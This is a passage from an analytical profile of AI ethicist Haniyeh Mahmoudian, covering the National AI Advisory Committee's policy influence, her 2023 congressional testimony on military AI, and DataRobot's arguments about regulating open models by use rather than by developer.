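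The two positions are compatible in principle, since one office can license frontier models while another agency pursues a lender that discriminates. They conflict when officials have limited time and money, and the committee's statement then favours addressing the harms that are already happening. The best argument for that order is that these harms are certain and have identifiable victims, while the experts disagreed about the larger ones. But uncertainty is a poor reason to postpone precautions against an irreversible disaster. Larsen's forecast that AI would soon surpass people on mathematics and programming benchmarks has also come true, which makes his timetable harder to dismiss, though it does not show that such systems will escape control.

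The statement is also lopsided, because it contains a warning against neglecting present harms and benefits but none against neglecting future dangers. The AI Futures findings of the same month partly make up for this by listing catastrophic risks and reporting proposals close to Larsen's, including licensing.

### Effect on policy

The committee's best claim to influence is President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023. The committee welcomed it within weeks in NAIAC's *In Support of the Executive Order* (2023). In the *Year-Two Insights Report*, NAIAC then set nine of its own earlier proposals or concerns beside parts of the order. Some pairs match better than others:

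| The committee in May 2023 | The order in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| A chief AI officer in each agency | Each agency must name a chief AI officer |
| A council to coordinate technology policy | A White House AI Council |
| A trial of NIST's framework in at least three agencies | Several agencies must adopt the framework |
| A new university to train digital staff for the government | Faster hiring of AI specialists |

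The first pair is similar enough to make influence plausible, but the White House could have had the same idea independently or taken it from someone else, and the report includes no account from the people who drafted the order. Another pair concerns a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, for which the order credits a separate task force that had already drawn up a plan. Another starts from the views of four members rather than a recommendation by the whole committee.

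The report also marks the committee's recommendation for an AI Safety Institute at NIST as implemented by the White House. But NIST had launched the institute in November 2023, and the committee made its recommendation that December. The recommendation could have affected how the institute developed, but it could not have led to its creation.

All nine pairs go back to the committee's first-year report, published in May 2023, before AI Futures held its first hearing. They are therefore not evidence that Mahmoudian's group influenced the order, and she shares any credit for that report with the rest of the committee.

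President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He replaced it with one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and in February the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, according to *February 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025). Revoking an order ends its instructions but does not by itself undo what agencies have already done.

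### Advice to Trump and the committee since 2025

The committee started a report for the next administration before the election. A draft was on the agenda in October 2024, according to NAIAC's *Meeting Agenda* (2024). Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) reports that members approved a draft on 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump took office, at an online meeting scheduled for one hour.

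The draft covers ten areas, including the workforce, education, health, small business and law enforcement. NAIAC took care to present its ideas as Trump's own, repeatedly citing the AI orders of his first term. It also wrongly credited him with signing, in December 2019, the law that created the committee. That law was part of a defense bill that Trump vetoed a year later and Congress passed over his veto.

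The committee also asked for a significant increase in the AI Safety Institute's budget of about $10 million, which the new administration was less likely to want. It argued that investors and customers would not trust AI without agreed tests. In the section on science, the committee recommended a review of AI funding across the research agencies. This resembles the AI Futures recommendations of 2024, but the draft does not say who wrote that section. None of the ten areas is specifically about open or off-frontier models.

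In March the committee voted to finalise the report, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). The report would go first to NIST and the Secretary of Commerce, then to the White House. A person familiar with the report said the committee's priorities were competitiveness, the workforce, and AI literacy and education.

Mahmoudian's term ran from April 2022 to April 2025, according to NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025). The other remaining founding members' terms ended the same month. The Secretary could have reappointed them, but it is unclear whether Mahmoudian still serves, because NIST does not publish the names of current members and asks people to request them by email.

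As of July 2026, NIST had no committee meetings scheduled. It was still taking nominations and said members might have to advise on subjects in Trump's AI Action Plan, such as infrastructure and AI diplomacy. If the three-year period runs from the first report, the next legally required report was due around May 2026, but NIST's page for the committee does not mention it. Four members who joined in September 2024 have terms until September 2027.

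## Positions on regulation and military AI, 2023 to 2026

On 18 July 2023 Mahmoudian testified on military AI before a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. She had been on NAIAC for 15 months and was co-chair of AI Futures. In her written statement, *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian* (2023), she mentioned that role and her job at DataRobot but said she spoke only for herself. However, the subcommittee listed her as DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist, and C4ISRNET, a defence news site, called her "an ethicist at the AI platform DataRobot".

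### Faster adoption, with conditions

Mahmoudian argued that the US had to adopt AI faster to keep its military advantage. Most of her examples were closer to maintenance and medicine than to combat. A model can use sensor data to predict when a part will fail, so mechanics can replace it in time. Sensors on soldiers can reveal fatigue before it leads to an injury. Injuries to muscles, bones and joints cause more than 10 million days of restricted duty in the Army each year and account for over 70% of the soldiers who are medically unfit to deploy. She also described AI that translates and sorts intelligence reports, protects military networks and looks for weaknesses in enemy networks.

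Her conditions were that the Department of Defense should train staff at every level according to their jobs, and apply an AI governance framework to its systems from data collection onwards. Another condition was that people should be able to monitor a system and intervene when it goes wrong.

Her most specific complaint was that procurement is so slow that a model can be out of date before it arrives. For example, the Army might order a model that predicts engine failures from temperature readings and wait three years for it. If mechanics fit a new cooling system in that time, the readings that used to precede a failure may no longer do so. Buying faster solves only part of the problem, because the model will keep going out of date after delivery and somebody has to check and retrain it.

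William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked what the department should change, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript *Man and Machine* (2024). Mahmoudian replied that the military was not her area of expertise and offered an idea from business. She said companies usually try out software before they buy it, and the trial goes much faster when the evaluation follows a standard procedure.

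A finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, supports her point. According to C4ISRNET, the office had reported a month earlier that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. But a standard test is easier to write for some systems than for others. The Army can check predicted engine failures against its repair records, but it has no comparable records for testing a system meant to advise commanders in a future war.

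The other two witnesses also wanted speed. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, said the US military generated 22 terabytes of data a day and wasted most of it. He wanted a central store of labelled data, which models could learn from. Scale already had $250 million in Pentagon funding, according to C4ISRNET. DataRobot also had defence agencies as customers, though Mahmoudian did not mention this to the subcommittee. Wang and Mahmoudian both recommended things their employers sold, labelled data in his case and tools for explaining models and managing their risks in hers.

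Klon Kitchen, of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had no product to sell. He told members that safeguards mattered, but that the US should manage AI's dangers as it went, because it would miss its chance if it waited for perfect safeguards. Mahmoudian wanted proper evaluation as part of every purchase, and Wang wanted each system tested against the Pentagon's ethical principles, but neither said what results a system would need to pass. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, asked what principles such testing should follow. Wang later replied in writing, promising a "comprehensive, risk-based" framework but naming no principles.

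Mahmoudian also claimed that developers already had the necessary methods to find and reduce bias, explain a model's decisions, protect privacy and monitor systems continuously, but that few used them routinely. This was largely true of predictive AI, for which DataRobot had been selling such tools for years. It was much less true of generative AI, because a language model can explain an answer plausibly in a way that has little to do with how it produced it. Three months later, AI Futures itself called for more research on explaining and validating models. The Pentagon only has to use the methods that exist, but where they don't, it may have to choose between waiting and buying systems that nobody can properly check.

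### Lethal decisions and artificial general intelligence

Gaetz also asked Mahmoudian what it would mean for the US, rather than China, to send 100,000 AI robot doctors to poorer countries. She answered more generally that oversight should depend on risk. She said an AI can choose which film to recommend, because a bad choice does little harm. For lethal decisions, she said, "we do not want the AI to make the decision", and AI should instead supply information and leave the judgment to people.

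Gaetz objected that this would limit how widely anyone could use the technology. Mahmoudian replied that good governance makes expansion easier, because the same standards and policies apply to every new use. That is true of policies, but an officer must still judge each target separately. If 100 drones each find a target at the same moment and one officer needs two minutes per target, the last decision comes more than three hours later. An enemy whose drones fire by themselves does not have to wait, and Wang told the same hearing that China's military was investing in autonomous drone swarms. Mahmoudian's rule may still be right, because an officer may notice that a target is an ambulance, but she did not acknowledge that it slows decisions.

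In his written statement, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline*, Kitchen (2023) called lethal autonomy perhaps the most contentious of AI's long-term challenges. He wanted clear guidelines to prevent "the loss of human control over life-and-death decisions" but did not propose any. Mahmoudian answered more plainly but did not explain what human oversight requires. It could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer approves an area and a time and lets the drones pick their targets within those limits.

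With half a minute left, Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, asked her which risks the subcommittee should know about. She named the risk of the US falling behind in military AI and did not mention bias or accidents, which is surprising from an ethicist, even with so little time. She was more balanced when Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, asked about research, telling him that investment in new capabilities should go together with investment in safety.

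When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether the US should consider an international treaty on military AI, she agreed that the problem needed international work. She spoke only of working with allies, though such a treaty would matter most for countries that are not allies.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said Elon Musk expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in five or six years. All three witnesses were sceptical. Wang called the concept ill-defined and thought such predictions distracted people from more important questions. He said current systems had trouble even with basic maths. Mahmoudian agreed with Kitchen that five years was "aspirational", but she thought the field was moving towards AGI and wanted research on safeguards to keep pace. The five years end in July 2028, so she may yet be right. Wang's example is out of date, because AI has since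 become very good at mathematics.

### DataRobot's article on open models

On 4 January 2024, six months after the hearing, DataRobot published *Open Source AI Models*, by Mahmoudian and Michael Schmidt, the company's chief technology officer, on its website. Much of the article summarizes *Generative AI Away from the Frontier*, and the rest gives DataRobot's opinion on regulation and recommends its software. A reader could easily take the whole article for the committee's view, because the subtitle refers to what NAIAC "Wants You to Know" and the biography under the article mentions Mahmoudian's seat on the committee.

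Even the article's summary differs from NAIAC's original. In the article, "off-frontier" typically means open. NAIAC placed open models both at the frontier and behind it, and its first recommendation covered off-frontier models that companies control. The difference matters because a company can withdraw an old model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw an open one, however advanced it is.

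Mahmoudian and Schmidt also said that open models are inherently more transparent, which makes problems easier to find and correct. NAIAC had noted this advantage in earlier open-source systems but warned that generative AI might be an exception. A programmer can work out what an ordinary program does by reading its code, but can learn far less from the billions of numbers in a language model. Developers who publish those numbers often don't release the training data.

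### Rules for models or rules for uses

NAIAC had left open where the government should regulate. Mahmoudian and Schmidt argued that regulation should focus on harm from particular uses, while developers followed guidelines for responsible AI. In their hospital example, a predictive model that identifies patients likely to be readmitted has a single use and needs the same kind of data it was trained on, so regulating the model is much the same as regulating its use. A language model, by contrast, can summarise patients' charts, suggest treatment plans and help doctors communicate with patients. These uses carry different risks, and a penalty on the model would affect all of them, including the harmless ones.

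Hospitals are a good case for this argument. If a model leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, the danger depends on how the summary is used. A doctor who compares it with the chart will catch the omission, but software that orders drugs from it may not. The developer usually doesn't know how the summaries will be used, but the hospital does, and it can test them on its own records and decide who must check them.

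The hospital still depends on the developer for some information. It may not know whether the training data covered children, or whether last month's update changed how the model handles allergies. If the law holds the hospital responsible for its use of the model, it should also require the developer to share such information.

Use-level rules do far less about people who want to cause harm. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open model to learn how to make a nerve agent is unlikely to comply with them. Making the weapon is already a crime, so a new rule against using a model to make it adds little, and the police may learn of the weapon only after an attack. The developer can act earlier, by testing what the model can do without its safeguards or by deciding not to release it. Dangerous information was the first risk on NAIAC's list. DataRobot's article includes this risk in the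 summary, but the rules it proposes do little to address it.

The software that the article recommends has the same limit. It lets an organisation check its uses of AI for bias, toxicity, performance and cost, which helps a hospital that wants to behave well. DataRobot also had an interest in whether the rules applied to uses of AI or to its developers. Rules on use would create demand for such tools. Rules on developers would mostly burden other companies, though they might make the models that DataRobot's customers use scarcer or more expensive.

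IBM, which also sells AI to businesses, took a similar position in Congress in 2023. According to CMSWire, IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules for specific uses, "not regulating the technology itself". CMSWire's writer suspected that this approach might protect profits better than consumers. Gary Marcus, a professor who testified with Montgomery, suggested a federal agency to review AI programs before public release.

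Mahmoudian and Schmidt's main objection to rules for developers was that they could hinder innovation, but they did not estimate by how much. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* argues in more detail for open models, which are cheaper than closed ones and which users can inspect and modify. A small developer that needed a licence to publish a model might decide not to publish it, and its users would lose a cheap option. The think tank also notes that US businesses increasingly use open models from Chinese developers. A US licensing rule would be hard to enforce against those developers, so it could burden American companies and leave much of the danger in place.

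Use-level rules have compliance costs too. Kitchen complained that the costs of complying with the EU's AI Act, which Kwartler had praised in 2021, would fall hardest on startups. Part of his complaint concerned the act's requirements for "high-risk" applications, which are use-level rules. Such rules can also duplicate work. If 500 hospitals use the same language model, all 500 may have to test it for a fault that the developer could have found once.

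Which drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how dangerous open models are, and in 2024 the government did not know. The head of the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, told Axios (2024) that officials could not yet measure very precisely the marginal risk of open systems, meaning the extra danger beyond what people could do without them. The agency therefore favoured allowing open models and monitoring the risks. That was a reasonable way to avoid banning something useful on little evidence. It works less well if the first clear evidence is a disaster, because by then thousands of people may have copies of the model.

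Legislators have since adopted some rules for developers. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training data, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier models in September 2024. According to GARP (2024), an association of risk managers, he was wary of overly restricting "a technology still in its infancy". A year later he signed a lighter law, under which large frontier developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, but need no permission to release a model. Both laws apply their heaviest duties to the most capable models, so those duties do little about the smaller and older open models that worried NAIAC.

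The White House has moved in the other direction. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and an executive order that December favour a "minimally burdensome" national framework and discourage states from making their own AI rules, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). Existing state laws still apply unless new federal rules or court cases displace them. Many AI bills in Congress have emphasised voluntary guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service. This treatment of developers is close to what DataRobot asked for in its article. The federal government has relied largely on agencies' existing powers to address harmful uses.

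### Standards and privacy

Mahmoudian and Schmidt also wanted the government to lead work on common standards, so that organisations would not each have to invent their own. In February 2024 DataRobot joined one such effort, NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, as a founding member. Mahmoudian spoke for the company in its announcement (DataRobot, 2024), where it stressed its "unwavering commitment" to safety and integrity in AI. The company did not say what work it would do or whether it would submit its own software to any test. More than 200 organisations joined at the start, so membership alone is a weak sign of commitment or influence. Membership did give DataRobot a chance to help shape standards that its software could then help customers meet. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

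Mahmoudian wanted more than voluntary standards on privacy. "We still need the foundation from the federal government," she told the electronics magazine EE Times, according to her profile on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts. She thought that practically everyone in the US was entitled to some privacy protections and that the federal government should take care of them. This view is in some tension with a preference for regulating how AI is used. A developer that collects people's posts to train a language model may invade their privacy before anyone has chosen a use for the model, so a privacy law would have to bind the developer as well.

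The US still has no uniform national rules on how companies process personal information to develop AI, according to CSIS's *Protecting Data Privacy as a Baseline for Responsible AI*. Congress has considered new privacy standards for more than a decade, and a House subcommittee held another hearing in June 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Keeps Holding Federal Privacy Hearings* attributes the deadlock to disputes over whether a federal law should override state privacy laws and whether people should be able to sue companies that break it. Mahmoudian's word "foundation" suggests a minimum that states could add to, but she did not address lawsuits in the quotation.
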